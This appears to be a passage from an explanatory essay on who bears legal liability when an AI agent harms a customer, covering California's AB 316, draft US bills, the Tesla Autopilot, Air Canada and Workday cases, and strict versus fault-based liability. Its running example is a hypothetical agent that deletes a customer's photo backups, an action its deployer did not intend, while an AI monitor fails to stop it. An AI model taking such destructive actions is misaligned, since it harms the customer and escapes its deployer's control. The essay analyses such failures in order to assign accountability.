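In California, a defendant that developed, modified or used AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), known as AB 316, added this rule to the state's law as *Civil Code section 1714.46*. The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The rule covers all four possible defendants in the photo case.

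Under AB 316, the photo company therefore can't defend itself by saying that the reviewer made the decision alone. The law firm Baker Botts calls this prohibition "narrow but targeted". The company can still argue that the loss was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that another person or company, such as the reviewer's supplier, was more at fault. Unforeseeability should be hard to argue if the supplier has published a miss rate.

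### Proposals in Congress

The SAFE AI Act would place more of the loss on developers. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a 19 November statement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, mentions civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Civil penalties would punish a developer but not necessarily compensate the customer. A discussion draft followed in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

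The customer in the photo case is such a third party, so she could have a claim against the agent's developer if the Act covered its model. The parties might then argue about what "unintended" means, because the photo company intended the agent to delete accounts, but not hers. The monitor's supplier might argue that its model took no action and only failed to prevent one. If the final text does not settle whether such failures count, the Act might not cover them.

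The draft is not law, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to bring the bill to the next one. The bill would let states keep stronger protections.

Other proposals take different approaches, and none of them is law either:

- Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports on Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when their agents cause harm.
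- A Senate draft from September would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Its final wording would decide whether AB 316 survived.
- A 2025 Senate bill would treat AI systems as products. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* explains that it covers AI components embedded in larger systems, which might include a monitor, and potential liability for both developers and deployers.
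- VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) describes a bill that would move in the opposite direction, by shielding developers from some lawsuits if they disclose how they trained and specified their models.

### What courts have decided so far

No court appears to have divided responsibility between a person who reviews an AI monitor's decisions and the company behind the system. The closest case concerns a fatal crash in which a driver using Tesla's Autopilot had reached down for a dropped phone. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver, who was supposed to be supervising the system, and 33% to Tesla. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, far more than the company's share of the compensation. Tesla said it would appeal.

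The verdict does not bind other courts, but it shows that a jury can blame an inattentive supervisor and still examine how the company designed and sold the system. No court did the same after the Tempe crash.

In two other decisions, companies had denied responsibility for what their software did. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about fares, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The same year, a federal judge in California let a job applicant proceed with a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screens candidates, on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. That ruling was preliminary and made under employment law, but it suggests that a supplier whose software takes over a decision may also take on some of the liability,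 a possibility that suppliers of approval reviewers should consider.

### Strict liability or fault

The liability rule determines who bears the loss of the photographs. Under fault-based liability, the customer bears it unless she proves that a defendant was careless. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it took every reasonable precaution.

One argument for strict liability concerns access to evidence. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, argued during the debate on an earlier EU proposal that a fault-based rule would make it very hard for claimants to get evidence about general-purpose AI. Customers do not know how the developer trained and tested a model.

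Liability rules also affect developers' incentives to make their systems safe. To decide whether a monitor was good enough, a court needs to know what better monitoring would have cost and how many more harmful actions it would have stopped. Judges will often get this wrong, and companies will prepare documents that make them look careful. The Institute for Law & AI wants developers to ask what would make their systems safe, not what would stop a regulator from proving that they broke a rule. A developer that pays for every loss has a reason to find out what better monitoring would cost and prevent, and to look for precautions that no court would have thought to require.

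The Institute for Law & AI regards the effect on innovation as the strongest argument against strict liability. It replies that developers would only pay for the harm they cause. This reply is not decisive, because developers do not collect all the benefits of their products. Suppose a monitor prevents $10 million of losses across its customers, fails to prevent another $1 million and earns its supplier $500,000. If the supplier had to pay for every miss, it would withdraw a very useful product. The innovation objection applies particularly to monitors, which rarely start the harm they fail to stop.

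Strict liability for developers alone could also make deployers careless. The photo company decided to let the agent delete backups, and it could have prevented the loss more easily than either supplier. A fault-based rule puts pressure on whoever made the bad decision. It also makes people explain their decisions, whereas a strictly liable company can pay without explaining. Baum and colleagues' idea of answerability without fault avoids this weakness by requiring reasons instead of money.

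The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted model bills for US states that apply both approaches. Under its strict liability bill, victims of catastrophic harm from a frontier model would not have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control, so a developer could not avoid liability by pointing to a human reviewer. The loss of the photographs was not catastrophic, so it fits better under the institute's separate product liability bill. Under that bill, courts would consider a model's human control mechanisms and testing when deciding whether it was defective. Developers, distributors and deployers could each have to pay the whole claim, then divide the cost according to their contributions to the harm.

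Suppose a customer loses $100,000, and a court assigns 50% of the liability to the photo company, 30% to the monitor's supplier and 20% to the agent's developer. If the supplier is bankrupt, the photo company and the developer have to cover its $30,000, so the customer still receives the full amount. For ordinary losses, this seems better than making either the monitor's supplier or the agent's developer pay for everything. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) likewise recommends combining approaches to AI agent liability that separately emphasise deterrence, market incentives and quick help for victims. The customer should not have to work out which model failed, but companies that hold the logs and negotiate with each other can reasonably argue about fault.

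Contracts can undo this division. A large developer may refuse to supply its model unless the photo company agrees to reimburse it for any claim, whoever caused the loss. Both of the Future of Life Institute's bills would void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto others. According to the institute's summary, the strict liability bill would also ban forced arbitration and liability waivers. Until a legislature passes a similar law, whoever approves the purchase of an agent or monitor should check both the miss rate and the reimbursement clause, because the company may be agreeing to pay for the supplier's mistakes as well as its own.
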